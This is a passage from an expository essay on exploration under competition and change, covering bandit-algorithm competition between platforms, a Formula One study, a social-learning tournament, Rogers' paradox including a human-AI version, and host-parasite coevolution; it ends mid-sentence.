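A lower search intensity does not necessarily mean less exploration. It makes a firm less willing to leave an option it prefers, but shocks also change which options it prefers and how strongly. A simpler model separates how long agents search from how many of them are searching. In *Absolute, average-based, and rank-based aspirations* by Denrell, Zeijen and colleagues (2025), each agent keeps its current option as long as the payoff reaches a certain threshold, which they call an aspiration. Otherwise it tries a new option at random. Payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each changes with probability q per period. The threshold that gives the highest average payoff in the long run is

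1 / (1 + √q),

and the average payoff that results is the same number. The best threshold falls as change becomes faster, in line with earlier research on job search and animal foraging.

The rest of the table comes from the same model. In the last column, agents count as exploring only if they give up an option with an above-average payoff. An agent whose current option has a payoff below 0.5 expects to gain immediately by switching, so switching is exploitation.

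| Chance of change q | Best threshold | Options tried per search | Share of agents searching | Share of agents exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.990 | 101 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.909 | 11 | 9.1% | 4.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.760 | 4.2 | 24.0% | 8.2% |
| 0.25 | 0.667 | 3.0 | 33.3% | 8.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.586 | 2.4 | 41.4% | 6.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.513 | 2.1 | 48.7% | 1.2% |

Faster change shortens each search but starts so many new ones that more agents are searching at any time. Exploration in the strict sense peaks at just under 9% of agents, when q is about 0.17, and then declines. It never stops while q is below 1, because these agents have no option like the safe coin, whose payoff never changes. Whether a firm should explore more or less under turbulence therefore depends partly on whether "more" means longer searches or more frequent ones.

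Denrell and colleagues were mainly interested in agents who judge themselves against others. If agents aim to beat the average, that target is the best one at every rate of change, because the average falls when change is faster. If they aim for a rank, the best target rises with the rate of change. At q = 0.01, each agent should try only to stay out of the bottom 9%, and at q = 0.25, out of the bottom third. The best rank target falls instead under some payoff distributions in which a few options are worth far more than the rest. When each kind of target is at its best level, all three produce the same average payoff, but agents who compare themselves with the average have the practical advantage of not having to estimate how fast the environment is changing.

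In these models, agents may observe one another, but no agent's choice changes what another can earn. For example, a simulated firm that finds an excellent product takes no customers from the others. Posen and Levinthal describe their firms as "competing independently against a common environment". In one check, they made a firm's chance of failing depend on its performance relative to the others, and their results held. This added competitive selection, but the surviving firms' payoffs still did not depend on their rivals' choices.

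### Formula One

Evidence from real firms is less consistent. Srikanth and Ungureanu (2025), in *Organizational adaptation in dynamic environments*, describe it as mixed, and suggest that this is partly because studies don't separate how readily firms explore from how widely. One of the more detailed studies is *Driving performance via exploration in changing environments* by Marino, Aversa and colleagues (2015), which covers 49 Formula One teams from 1981 to 2010. Each year, the sport's governing body, the FIA, issues new technical rules and the teams design new cars.

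Three coders scored each year's rule changes from 0 (no change) to 3 (radical change) in six areas, such as the engine and the aerodynamics, and averaged the scores. They scored each team's exploration on the same scale, counting only new technology beyond what the rules required. A team's performance is the season winner's average finishing place divided by the team's own, so the winner scores 1. The data contain 345 observations, one per team per season.

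Performance first rose with exploration and then fell. According to the regression coefficients, the best level of exploration is about

(0.258 − 0.127 × size of the rule change) / 0.112.

The best level of exploration was lower when rule changes were larger. It was 2.1 for a rule change one standard deviation below the average size and 1.1 for a change one standard deviation above it.

The average team scored only 0.79 for exploration, below the estimated best level after both small and large rule changes, so these results do not mean that teams were exploring too much. Moving from 0.79 to the best level would raise predicted performance by about 0.10 after a small rule change, but by only about 0.005 after a large one. The figure of 2.1 is nearly three standard deviations above the average team's exploration, so it is based on very few cars.

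Marino and colleagues attribute the result to the need for a new component to work with the rest of the car. When the rules have already forced engineers to redesign many parts, an additional experiment is harder to fit in and the team has little time to correct mistakes. Marino and colleagues do not attribute the result to knowledge becoming outdated, since the rules change on a regular schedule.

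They illustrate this with the 2009 season, when the FIA changed the rules for every major part of the car and banned testing during the season. It also allowed teams to install a device that stored energy from braking and released it as 80 extra horsepower for up to 6.6 seconds per lap. Ferrari, McLaren, BMW and Renault began the season with the device. It gained them two or three tenths of a second on their best laps, but it added about 30 kilograms that they could not move around to balance the car, and it often broke down. Brawn GP and Red Bull did without it and improved their aerodynamics. Together they won 14 of the 17 races, and they finished first and second in the championship. By contrast, Williams won the 1993 championship with an exceptionally experimental car in a year of minor rule changes.

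The 2009 example depends on what counts as exploration. Brawn GP's main improvement was a new design for the underside of the car, which Marino and colleagues class as a refinement, although rival teams disputed its legality. The study also compares a team's exploration with its results in the same season, so it may miss much of the benefit. Teams did not get the full benefit of the energy device until 2011, when they combined it with an adjustable rear wing flap. The coders measured how new a car's technology was, not why the team chose it. A team that installs an untried part because it expects to win with it immediately is not exploring in the sense of accepting worse expected results in order to learn.

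Formula One teams compete directly, since one team can move up only if another moves down. But the study measures changes in the rules, not how a rival's new design affects the value of exploring. Competition did influence at least one of the rule changes, because the FIA intended the 2009 rules partly to end the dominance of a few teams. Marino and colleagues repeated their analysis without the 2009 season and got much the same result.

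## Two platforms that compete for the same users

A search engine learns which ranking of results works best by trying different rankings on its users. Some users get worse results than the search engine could have given them, and they can switch to a competitor. *The Perils of Exploration under Competition* (Aridor, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives Google and Bing as an example of this tension. When such firms explore, they lose users as well as immediate payoff, and they also lose the data those users would have provided.

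*Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) combines theorems about this problem with the simulations from 2019. In its model, two firms face the same bandit problem, in which each option has a fixed success rate that neither firm knows. Users arrive one at a time, and each chooses a firm. The firm picks an option for that user, such as a list of search results, and the user is either satisfied or not. Only the chosen firm observes the outcome. Each firm wants to attract as many users as possible, but it commits to a learning algorithm before the first user arrives, and the algorithm does not react to the rival or to market share. Other researchers use "competing bandits" for a different model, in which the options have preferences among the players (*Regret Analysis of Sleeping Competing Bandits*, 2026).

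Exploring can harm a firm by driving its users to a rival. The firm gives some users an option that looks worse than the best one it knows, so its average quality falls below that of a greedy rival with the same data. Users who prefer higher quality move to the rival, which then has more users to learn from, while the exploring firm has fewer. The exploring firm therefore takes longer to benefit from its experiments, and in the meantime its quality falls further behind and more users leave. Aridor and colleagues call the extreme case a "death spiral". How far the process goes depends on how sharply users respond to differences in quality.

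### If every user picks the better-looking firm

In the theoretical version of the model, users do not see how earlier users fared. They know both firms' algorithms, their own place in the queue and how likely each option is to be good, and they use this to work out what quality to expect from each firm. Suppose they always pick the firm with the higher expected quality and toss a fair coin if the two are equal. If one firm is greedy and the other would make its first non-greedy choice for its nth customer, every user from the nth onward picks the greedy firm.

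For example, suppose a firm plans to experiment on its tenth customer and is greedy until then, while its rival is always greedy. The first nine users expect the same quality from both firms and choose at random. The tenth user does not know how many customers each firm has had, but there is a 1 in 512 chance that all nine chose the first firm, which would then experiment on the tenth. This possibility lowers the firm's expected quality very slightly, which is enough to send the user to the rival. The rival then has more data and the first firm has nothing new, so the eleventh user and everyone after that also choose the rival. The first firm is left with at most nine customers and never runs the experiment.

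Greedy choice is therefore a weakly dominant strategy, meaning that no other algorithm attracts more users, whatever the rival does. In the only equilibrium, both firms choose greedily. The proof assumes that any option could turn out to be the best and that no two options look equally good, so departing from greedy choice always means picking an option that looks worse at the time. The result also depends on how users break ties. If they always favour one firm when the two look equal, that firm can win every user without learning anything, by sticking with the option that looked best at the start.

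### If some users choose at random

A few users who choose between the firms at random, perhaps because they know neither firm's reputation, guarantee an exploring firm some data. That firm can then win if it learns sufficiently better than its rival. Aridor and colleagues measure a learner by its expected shortfall, or how much worse its nth customer does on average than a customer who gets the best option. A greedy firm may get stuck with the wrong option, so its shortfall often stays above some positive level. An algorithm that explores at random at a declining rate can reduce its shortfall roughly as n^(−1/3), and Thompson sampling can reduce it roughly as n^(−1/2).

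Let ε be the probability that a user picks the worse-looking firm. The better learner eventually wins all the users who don't choose at random if, for every n above some threshold,

its shortfall after εn/2 customers < ½ × the rival's shortfall after n customers.

The better learner must therefore be at least twice as good as the rival with a small fraction of the rival's data. If 10% of users choose at random (ε = 0.05), and ignoring the constants in the rates above, Thompson sampling meets this condition after 16,000 users against a greedy firm with a permanent shortfall of 0.1, and after about 4.1 million against the algorithm with the n^(−1/3) rate. The better learner might win sooner, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. A real firm might also run out of money before then. The proof assumes that neither firm's expected quality declines as it serves more users, and that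 neither algorithm depends on the total number of users.

Any learner that explores can nevertheless lose to a diluted version of itself. The diluted version runs the same algorithm for some of its users. It gives the remaining share p the option that currently looks best and discards the results. Once the original starts exploring, the diluted version looks slightly better and wins all the users who don't choose at random. The original then learns from a share ε of all users, while the diluted version learns from a share (1 − ε)(1 − p). The diluted version stays ahead as long as it learns from more users than the original. With ε at 0.05, it has 19 times as many users as the original, so p can be as high as 94%.

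This often leaves no stable pair of algorithms. If one firm explores, its rival can gain by exploring a little less. If both are greedy and there are enough users, either firm can gain by switching to Thompson sampling. Both firms settle on the best learner only if they choose from a limited set of algorithms in which one is much better than the rest.

### If users respond gradually

Aridor and colleagues consider a smooth response more realistic. Users then divide almost evenly between firms of nearly equal quality, and the split shifts gradually as the difference grows. A firm that looks slightly worse because it is exploring loses only a few users, so it still gets enough data to catch up. A learner can now win if its shortfall is smaller than the rival's by some fixed percentage when it has slightly less data. It no longer needs half the rival's shortfall with a small fraction of the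 data. The proof also assumes that the better learner's shortfall falls toward zero and that every user has at least some minimum chance of choosing either firm.

But the victory may be small. The theorem guarantees that the better learner eventually attracts each user with probability at least

1/2 + (c × α × the rival's shortfall) / 4,

where c is the minimum rate at which choices respond to small differences in quality, and α is the fraction by which the better learner's shortfall is smaller. If c is 0.5, α is 0.4 and the rival's shortfall is 0.1, the guaranteed probability is only 50.5%. The same gradual response that protects an exploring firm early on also limits what it gains from learning more.

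### Simulated market shares

In the simulations, users know nothing about the algorithms and choose the firm whose last 100 customers had the higher average satisfaction. Each firm first serves some customers in a warm-up period, and then 2,000 users choose between the firms. Both firms have the same ten options. Aridor and colleagues ran the simulation 1,000 times for each of three bandit problems. They compared Thompson sampling with a greedy algorithm and with epsilon-greedy, which picks a random option 5% of the time and is otherwise greedy.

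The table shows the average market share of a firm using Thompson sampling against a greedy firm, with a margin of error of two or three percentage points.

| Success rates of the ten options | Warm-up of 20 customers | Warm-up of 250 | Warm-up of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many very high or very low | 31% | 72% | 75% |
| Spread evenly between 25% and 75% | 44% | 52% | 58% |
| One at 70%, nine at 50% | 68% | 62% | 65% |

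After a short warm-up, the greedy firm won in the first two problems and lost in the third. In the first problem, a firm that tries an unfamiliar option may give its user something that nearly always fails. In the third, even the worst choice lowers the chance of success by only 20 percentage points, and Thompson sampling seems to find the best option quickly. A longer warm-up helped Thompson sampling in the first two problems because it could do its most harmful exploring before users could leave. In the theoretical version with such users, greedy choice always wins, mainly because the firm knows how likely each option is to be good, whereas the simulated firm starts from an arbitrary assumption.

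The early rounds often decided which firm got nearly all the users. In the first problem with a short warm-up, the last time a user chose a different firm from the previous user came, on average, after 68 of the 2,000 users. In at least half of the runs, every user chose the same firm. The 31% share is therefore mostly an average of runs in which Thompson sampling got nearly all the users and runs in which it got almost none.

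An algorithm can also be worse on average and still win more users. In the third problem, a greedy firm that has found the best option does slightly better than Thompson sampling because it no longer experiments on customers. A greedy firm stuck on a worse option does much worse. The size of these differences affects the average, but users consider only which firm is ahead. In the first problem, the greedy firm won 56% of users against epsilon-greedy even after a warm-up of 500 customers, although epsilon-greedy has the better average score in the long run.

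Random users helped Thompson sampling, but slowly. When 10% of users chose a firm at random in the first problem, Thompson sampling's share against the greedy firm was 43% over 2,000 users and 76% over 10,000. Without random users, its share stayed at about 30% however long the competition lasted.

A market of greedy firms might still explore collectively, since each could settle on a different option and users could move to the firm with the best one. Aridor and colleagues tested this by adding more greedy firms. Users were no better off, and sometimes slightly worse off.

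### The value of entering first

A firm that enters the market early can explore while its users have nowhere else to go. In the first problem, Aridor and colleagues let one firm serve 200 extra customers before its rival entered. A greedy entrant then won 12% of the remaining users if the first firm used Thompson sampling, and 30% if the first firm was greedy. An entrant that used Thompson sampling won only 0.3% and 17% in the same two cases. The first firm therefore did better by exploring, while the entrant did better by being greedy.

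Exploring helps the first firm only if it has the market to itself for long enough. After a head start of only 50 customers, the greedy entrant won 39% of the market against a first firm using Thompson sampling and 33% against a greedy one, so the first firm would have done better not to explore.

An early start gives a firm both data and a reputation, and further simulations separated their effects. When the first firm used Thompson sampling, the greedy entrant won 34% of users if the first firm kept only the reputation from its 200 extra customers, and 15% if the first firm kept only the data. The data therefore accounted for most of the advantage. Exploration can be very useful to a firm that is temporarily protected from competition, and the knowledge the firm gains makes it harder for others to enter.

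### The inverted U between competition and exploration

Economists have long discussed an inverted U between competition and innovation, in which firms innovate most under moderate competition and less under very little or a great deal. The idea goes back to Joseph Schumpeter in 1942. Earlier explanations rely on research costs and the profits from new products, while Aridor and colleagues derive a similar curve from the users a firm loses by exploring. Posen and Levinthal found a different curve, which relates exploration to the rate of environmental change.

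Competition is strongest when users move at once to the firm that looks better, and firms then do best by choosing greedily. If some users choose at random, or if users respond gradually, firms have a reason to adopt better learning algorithms. If all users choose at random, a better algorithm attracts no additional users, so a firm that cares only about its number of users has no reason to adopt one.

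The simulations give a similar curve, with the case of a firm that enters early falling in the middle. They do not test the effect of having no competition, because Aridor and colleagues assume that a monopolist uses the greedy algorithm, which is easier to deploy, since users have no alternative. They acknowledge that a monopolist whose income depended on users' satisfaction would choose the best learning algorithm. Exploration would then be strongest without competition, and the curve would no longer be an inverted U. The evidence that intense competition discourages exploration is much better than the evidence that a lack of competition does.

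### Being different from rivals

Competition can also reward variety. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) models people who use AI tools to produce content and earn less when others produce the same thing. Suppose there are two types of content, worth 3 and 2, and two producers who split the value if they choose the same type. A producer with no competitor would always choose the first type. If both producers choose it, each earns 1.5, and either could earn 2 by switching. In the symmetric equilibrium, each chooses the first type 80% of the time. A producer then earns the same average amount from either type, since 3 × (0.2 + 0.8/2) = 2 × (0.8 + 0.2/2) = 1.8. Raghavan proves that choices become more varied when there are more producers or a larger penalty for choosing the same type. With two or more producers, however, the equilibrium is never more varied than would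 be best for everyone together.

He also tested the idea with six small language models playing Scattergories, a game in which players name something in a given category that starts with a certain letter. Players who gave the same valid answer split the point. Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time when it played alone, compared with 68% for Phi 3.5. With more players, Phi 3.5 scored higher because it could give a wider range of correct answers. When each player could choose between the two models, a clear majority in the larger games did best with Phi 3.5. In a similar experiment with four image generators, the one that performed best alone did not take the whole market either.

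None of this involves exploration. Like the player in rock-paper-scissors, the producers in the model vary their choices although they already know what each one is worth. They also sacrifice nothing on average, since both types have an expected payoff of 1.8. Conversely, two firms can explore a great deal without becoming different. If both use Thompson sampling on the same fixed bandit problem, they usually end up offering the same best option.

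But crowding can make exploration worthwhile. In a variation on Raghavan's example, suppose the second type yields either 0 or 2 with equal probability, and a producer has to try it to find out. A single producer would never try it, because the first type yields 3. If a rival always chooses the first type, that type yields only 1.5. Trying the second type then yields 0.5 less on average, but has a one-half chance of revealing an option that yields 0.5 more per round, so it is worthwhile if more than two rounds remain afterward.

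In the competing-bandits model, a rival's choice never lowers an option's reward. *Competitive Multi-armed Bandit Games for Resource Sharing* (2025) combines crowding with learning. Players have to learn what the options are worth, and if several choose the same option, only one of them, picked at random, can use it. With crowding, a player has reason to explore because a rival makes the familiar option less rewarding, but that reason may disappear once the player has learned enough about the alternatives.

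### Rivals without a changing environment

In the competing-bandits model, firms compete in a world that never changes. A rival can take away a firm's users and data, but it can't make the firm's existing knowledge outdated. The results therefore show the effect of competition alone, which often discourages exploration. They do not cover the case where competitors also keep changing which option is best. Aridor and colleagues leave that case to future work and expect it to matter most for competition between mature firms.

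Change could make exploration either more or less worthwhile. A firm that explored during a head start would have to explore again when its data became outdated, this time while a rival could take its users. But a greedy rival might be stuck with an option that had become worse, and would then lose users itself.

*Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026) comes closer to such a market. In some of its simulations, several platforms learn at the same time with Exp3, the randomized algorithm for the rigged casino. Each platform sees only its own payoffs, which can change because the others are learning. But the designers set the rate of exploration in advance. By their formula, each platform chooses at random about 3.4% of the time in all 4,096 rounds. So the platforms keep exploring whether or not a greedier platform would attract more users.

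The main model also leaves out prices. A firm that could charge less while it experimented might keep the users it would otherwise lose, and Aridor and colleagues suggest this could prevent a death spiral. Sharing data would also keep the exploring firm from falling behind in what it knows. But *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) cites earlier work by Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris, in which agents who can see one another's results have an incentive to let others explore.

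## A tournament in which copying beat exploring

Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, tested how strong the incentive to let others explore is when the environment keeps changing. They offered €10,000 for the best learning strategy in a simulated world where agents could learn alone or by copying, and received 104 entries, mostly from academics. The winner, a program called discountmachine, learned almost entirely by copying, although earlier theory had predicted that a mixture of the two kinds of learning would do best.

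### The rules

Each simulation had 100 agents and a bandit problem with 100 options, called behaviours. The payoffs came from an exponential distribution, in which most values are low and a few are very high. In every round, each behaviour had a fixed chance of getting a new payoff from the same distribution. Agents were born knowing no behaviours, and in each round an agent made one of three moves:

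- Innovate: the agent learned the exact payoff of a random behaviour it did not yet know.
- Observe: the agent learned which behaviour another agent was using and roughly what it paid.
- Exploit: the agent used a behaviour it knew and received the payoff.

An agent gives up a round of payoff whether it innovates or observes, so in a sense observing is exploring too. But unless an observer makes a mistake, it learns only what another agent already does, so innovating is the only deliberate way to bring a new behaviour into the population.

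Observing was also less reliable. In the first stage, the observer had a 5% chance of learning a random behaviour instead of the one it saw, and it recorded the payoff with a random error.

In each round, every agent had a 1 in 50 chance of dying and being replaced by another agent's offspring. An agent's chance of being the parent was proportional to its average payoff per round of life. The offspring had a 1 in 50 chance of switching to another strategy in the simulation, and otherwise used its parent's. Each simulation ran for 10,000 rounds, and a strategy's score was its average share of the population over the last 2,500.

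In the first stage, strategies competed in pairs, and each payoff had a 1% chance of changing per round. The ten best then competed all at once while the organizers varied the rate of change, the copying errors and the number of agents an observer could see. In a follow-up, *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge*, Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2011) report 50 simulations of each of 280 combinations of these conditions, plus 1,000 simulations under randomly chosen conditions.

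### Why observing won

In the first stage, strategies that did more of their learning by observing scored higher. Rendell and colleagues attribute this to a kind of filtering. Agents usually exploit the best behaviour they know, so an observer sees a selection of good behaviours, while an innovator draws at random from all of them.

If behaviours have an average payoff of 10, an agent that innovates finds one worth 10 on average. Copying an agent that has picked the better of two behaviours yields 15 on average, and copying one that has picked the best of five yields about 23. Copying therefore helped even when observers learned nothing about payoffs. When the organizers changed the simulation so that observers could not benefit from other agents' choice of better behaviours, copying did poorly.

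Copying beat exploring even though 53% of observations in the first stage taught the agent nothing new, nearly always because it already knew the behaviour it saw.

Copied information was also fairly recent. An observer sees what another agent did and what payoff it received in the previous round, according to *Generation and Analysis of Strategies in an Evolutionary Social Learning Game* (Carr, 2012). If a behaviour's payoff drops, agents who know a better behaviour can switch at once, and observers then see the replacement. This weakens the usual objection to copying in a changing environment, that it spreads outdated behaviour.

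The organizers also rewrote discountmachine so that it could only innovate. This version finished last in the final stage. In a direct contest with the original, it established itself only when each payoff had a 50% chance of changing every round.

### When the winner learned

An agent earns nothing while it learns, so strategies that spent too many rounds learning did badly. The successful ones exploited for long stretches and learned mainly when average payoffs fell, starting less than three rounds after the drop.

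Discountmachine also estimated how long its information would stay useful. Fogarty, Rendell and Laland (2012), in *Mental time travel, memory and the social learning strategies tournament*, describe how. An agent divided the number of payoff changes it had noticed by the number of rounds it had known the behaviours, which gave an estimated rate of change, p. If it had last seen a behaviour pay w, i rounds ago, it expected the behaviour to pay

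w(1 − p)^i + m(1 − (1 − p)^i),

where m is the estimated average payoff of all behaviours. For example, if a behaviour paid 30 twenty rounds ago and the average is 10, the agent expects about 26 when p is 1%, but only about 12 when p is 10%.

The agent then compared the expected payoffs from exploiting and from learning more, giving later payoffs less weight. It kept exploiting if its best behaviour was still likely to yield a high payoff, and learned again when the expected improvement outweighed the loss of rounds spent learning. It could innovate only if it belonged to the founding generation of a simulation.

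The runner-up, intergeneration, used the same formula to discount old information. Another entry ignored anything it had learned more than 25 rounds earlier, whatever the actual rate of change, and finished 34th in the first stage. Fogarty and colleagues found the highest median score among entries that used their memory to predict change. But in the original analysis, estimating the rate of change made no clear difference once the analysis accounted for other factors, such as how much a strategy learned and observed. The estimate may have helped mainly by improving the timing of learning.

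Carr built a strategy that predicts how each move will affect later payoffs, and it outperformed discountmachine in a variety of similar environments. For a smaller version of the game, Carr also computed a strategy that is nearly the best response to itself. It mostly observed and exploited, but it quickly switched to innovating after a sudden, large change in payoffs and went back to observing once it had learned how to respond. An agent can therefore benefit from being able to explore even if it rarely does so.

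### Faster change and cheaper observing

All ten finalists spent more rounds learning when payoffs changed faster, though the best ones increased their learning only up to a certain level. Strategies that relied on observing others still won. This conflicts with the finding that faster change favours more innovation and less copying, which *Social learning and memory* describes as one of the most consistent results in the field. That finding depends on assumptions about how many behaviours an individual can know. The 2011 follow-up suggests that copiers coped well in the tournament because they knew several behaviours and could switch as soon as one stopped yielding a good payoff.

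Observing used up a move but carried no other penalty. The organizers varied how many others an agent could see in one move, and strategies that relied on observing did best even when they saw only one. Letting agents see more others per move mainly changed the top of the ranking, where intergeneration overtook discountmachine. Intergeneration also ranked above discountmachine when the environment was more stable. Larger copying errors made almost no difference to the ranking.

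### Where new behaviour came from

Some of the new behaviour came from finalists that still innovated, and some came from copying errors. An agent that copied the wrong behaviour still recorded the payoff of the one it had observed, so it could mistake an untested behaviour for a good one and try it. If the behaviour was good, others could copy it. Copying errors therefore led agents to test new behaviours for the population even when they were only trying to exploit what looked best.

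When the organizers removed these errors, populations that learned only by observing could not keep their average payoffs high. Discountmachine and intergeneration still finished first and second against the other finalists, because their opponents supplied the innovations.

In the follow-up, when more than about 70% of learning was by observation, nearly all of the 100 behaviours were known to at least one agent, but most agents used only one or two. Knowledge could last tens or even hundreds of generations because agents passed it on before they died. The behaviours in use changed much faster, since agents dropped them when their payoffs fell. When the environment changed faster, agents used a wider range of behaviours and spread themselves more evenly among them.

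These are mostly correlations, but further simulations support the role of errors. Without errors, populations knew and used fewer behaviours, and with some strategies the behaviours in use lasted up to seven times as long. When agents only observed and never made mistakes, the amount of knowledge fell almost to zero. Copying can preserve a large stock of old behaviours, which reduces the need to explore after a change, but new behaviours have to come from another source.

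The better a finalist did in the tournament, the lower the average payoff tended to be in a population that used only that strategy. When all ten finalists competed together, agents also earned less than some of the lower-ranked strategies earned alone. Rendell and colleagues call this effect parasitic, because agents that only copy can invade a population whose agents also innovate, lowering its average payoff.

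*The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* describes a later tournament in which agents could improve behaviours they already knew. Refining was generally not worthwhile, even though refined behaviours brought higher rewards. Strategies that refined only under certain conditions did best while behaviour was still improving, and simple copiers thrived once behaviour was highly refined.

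Both results come from agents competing to reproduce. In the first tournament, a behaviour's payoff didn't depend on how many agents used it, and no agent could keep a discovery secret. Copying would be less attractive if the payoff fell as more agents used a behaviour, or if the agents were firms that could hide or patent their discoveries.

### Rogers' paradox

The anthropologist Alan Rogers had already found a reason to doubt that copying benefits a population. In *Does biology constrain culture* (1988), he modeled agents that either learn for themselves or copy others, which takes less effort.

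Suppose one behaviour earns 100 coins and all others earn nothing. In each generation, there is a 10% chance that the right behaviour changes to one nobody has used before. An explorer always finds the right behaviour but spends 25 coins on the search, which leaves 75. A copier spends nothing and imitates a random member of the previous generation. It is right only if that agent was right and the environment has not changed since. If s is the share of copiers, their chance x of being right satisfies

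x = 0.9 × (1 − s + s·x).

The table gives the average earnings that follow from this.

| Share of copiers | Coins per copier | Coins per explorer | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 90 | 75 | 75 |
| 41% | 84 | 75 | 79 |
| 67% | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 90% | 47 | 75 | 50 |
| Everyone | 0 | – | 0 |

Copiers earn more than explorers while they are rare, because nearly everyone they might imitate has just explored. As copying spreads, copiers increasingly imitate other copiers, whose behaviour may be several generations out of date. If the more successful type becomes more common, the population settles at two thirds copiers and one third explorers. Explorers survive, but they earn no more than copiers, and the population earns no more than it would if nobody could copy. The population would earn the most with about 41% copiers, but copying would keep spreading because copiers would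 still earn about 9 coins more than explorers.

Fogarty and colleagues note that this is not strictly a paradox, because copying becomes less profitable as more agents do it. *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* finds the same decline in a bandit problem with changing payoffs, where copiers' payoff tends toward zero as their share increases.

Here, change does keep exploration going. If u is the chance of change and c is the cost of exploring as a fraction of the right behaviour's value, the final share of explorers is

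u(1 − c) / ((1 − u)c),

until u reaches c and everyone explores. With a cost of 25%, explorers make up 3% of the population when the chance of change is 1%, and a third when it is 10%. Faster change never makes exploring pointless, as it did with the mystery coin, because explorers can use what they learn before the environment changes again.

The tournament's copiers needed far fewer explorers. They saw recent results from agents that had chosen among several behaviours, and their own mistakes introduced some new behaviours. Copiers in the Rogers example have neither advantage.

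### Ways out of the paradox

A copier that can recognize failure does much better. In 2007, Enquist and colleagues proposed a strategy called critical social learning, in which an agent copies first and explores only if the copied behaviour is unsatisfactory. *When does selection favor learning from the old?* reports that this strategy outcompetes both pure copying and pure individual learning.

In the coin example, if all agents are critical learners, each earns 100 coins in the 90% of generations without a change and 75 in the rest, for an average of 97.5. They all explore, but only after a change, so there is less exploration than in the mixed population, where a third of agents explore all the time. The result assumes that agents can tell at no cost when a copied behaviour has failed, which is harder if the consequences take years to appear.

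The same paper states more generally that copying raises a population's average success only if it makes individual learning easier or more accurate. Critical learning meets this condition because agents spend effort exploring only when copying fails. Letting agents of different ages learn from one another does not by itself solve the problem.

Another solution is for those who use an explorer's information to reward the explorer. In the model from *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable*, individuals benefit from being listened to, and listeners prefer original opinions because a variety of opinions helps them judge better.

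### Copying among people and AI systems

People also copy heavily when they can see which solution is winning. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* examined contests in which programmers could reuse earlier entries. Only 3.8% of entries had at least half new lines, and half of all entries were very similar to the current leader. These figures don't measure whether the programmers copied too much. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* reports that several research groups have found that people in laboratory experiments copy less than would be best for them.

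Economic theory predicts that agents who can see others' results will explore less than is best for the group. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* describes the evidence for this in people as mixed, though several experiments found less exploration in groups.

Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, ask what happens if people can also learn from an AI system that learns from everyone. They simulate 1,000 agents in an environment where the right behaviour has a 1% chance of changing each round. An agent that learns for itself finds the right behaviour 62.7% of the time. Agents with the right behaviour have a 93% chance of surviving a round, compared with 85% for the others. Learning from the AI system carries no penalty, and its answers are as accurate as the population's average knowledge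 in the previous round.

The AI system left the population no better adapted in the long run than it would have been with individual learning alone. Because agents could get answers without effort, fewer of them learned for themselves, and the system had less new information to pass on. Making the system easier to use relative to copying another person did not change the result.

*When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) extends the simulation to three AI systems. The paradox reappears in the basic version but disappears when each learner is matched with a suitable agent to learn from. Both papers use highly simplified agents, so they support a conditional claim that easily available AI answers can weaken the incentive to explore, and that the harm depends on how well people judge when and from whom to copy.

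## Bacteria and viruses that evolve against each other

In the tournament, the organizers set how fast payoffs changed, and agents couldn't affect it. Bacteria and the viruses that infect them, called phages, change each other's environment. When bacteria evolve resistance, phages need a new way to infect them, and once phages evolve one, the bacteria need a new defence. These new traits come largely from mutations, and the mutation rate can itself evolve. Biologists can therefore measure whether living with an evolving enemy makes a population explore more by mutating faster.

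### Van Valen's hypothesis

Van Valen proposed in 1973 that rivalry between species could keep evolution going forever. He wanted to explain why, in the fossil record, the chance that a species or genus within a group of related organisms would die out seemed not to depend on how long it had existed. If 10% of the genera in a group die out every million years, a genus that has lasted twenty million years has the same 10% chance of disappearing in the next million as one that has just appeared. This is odd if species become better adapted over time, because older ones should then be less likely to die out.

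Van Valen answered that their enemies and competitors adapt too. As Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues recount in *Running with the Red Queen* (2014), biologists had pictured evolution as climbing a hill. A species would slow to a halt near the top and start again only when its physical surroundings changed. Van Valen wrote that the Red Queen "does not need changes in the physical environment", because other species are themselves a changing environment. Each improvement in one species provokes a countermeasure in another, so both keep evolving while their average success stays the same. Later researchers have questioned how strongly the fossils support his "Law of Constant Extinction", but the idea that rivalry keeps species evolving has survived those doubts.

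### Endless evolution or a standstill

Whether rivalry is enough to sustain evolution depends on how much one species' gain hurts the others. Nils Stenseth and John Maynard Smith analysed this in 1984 using a species' lag, which is how far it falls short of the best it could do in its current environment. When a species evolves, it reduces its own lag but increases its rivals'.

A simplified example, which is not their model, shows why the size of this effect matters. Two species each start with a lag of 100, and each closes a tenth of its current lag in every step. Each unit that one species gains adds b units to the other's lag. If b is 0.5, both lags fall below 1 within 100 steps and evolution nearly stops. If b is 1, both lags stay at 100 and the species keep evolving forever. If b is 1.2, the lags grow about sevenfold in 100 steps, and one of the species will probably die out eventually.

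In this example, evolution continues at a steady pace only if one species' gain exactly equals the other's loss, as Van Valen had assumed. Stenseth and Maynard Smith also let species die out and new ones form. In their model, species in a constant physical environment either keep evolving or stop until that environment changes, so rivalry alone does not guarantee endless change.

Researchers have since looked for the conditions that lead to each outcome. According to Brockhurst and colleagues, species that compete for the same resource tend to diverge, which weakens the competition. Similarly, the producers in Raghavan's model earned more by making different content. In the simulations of *Evolution to alternative levels of stable diversity* (2021), most randomly chosen forms of unequal competition led to a stable community, but some produced cycles that never ended.

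Endless change is more likely when one species benefits by harming the other and both are under similar pressure to adapt. Parasites and hosts often meet both conditions. Predators and prey often don't meet the second, because prey die if they fail to escape, while a predator that fails to catch them only misses a meal.

Even endless change need not involve anything new. Brockhurst and colleagues distinguish three patterns of Red Queen evolution:

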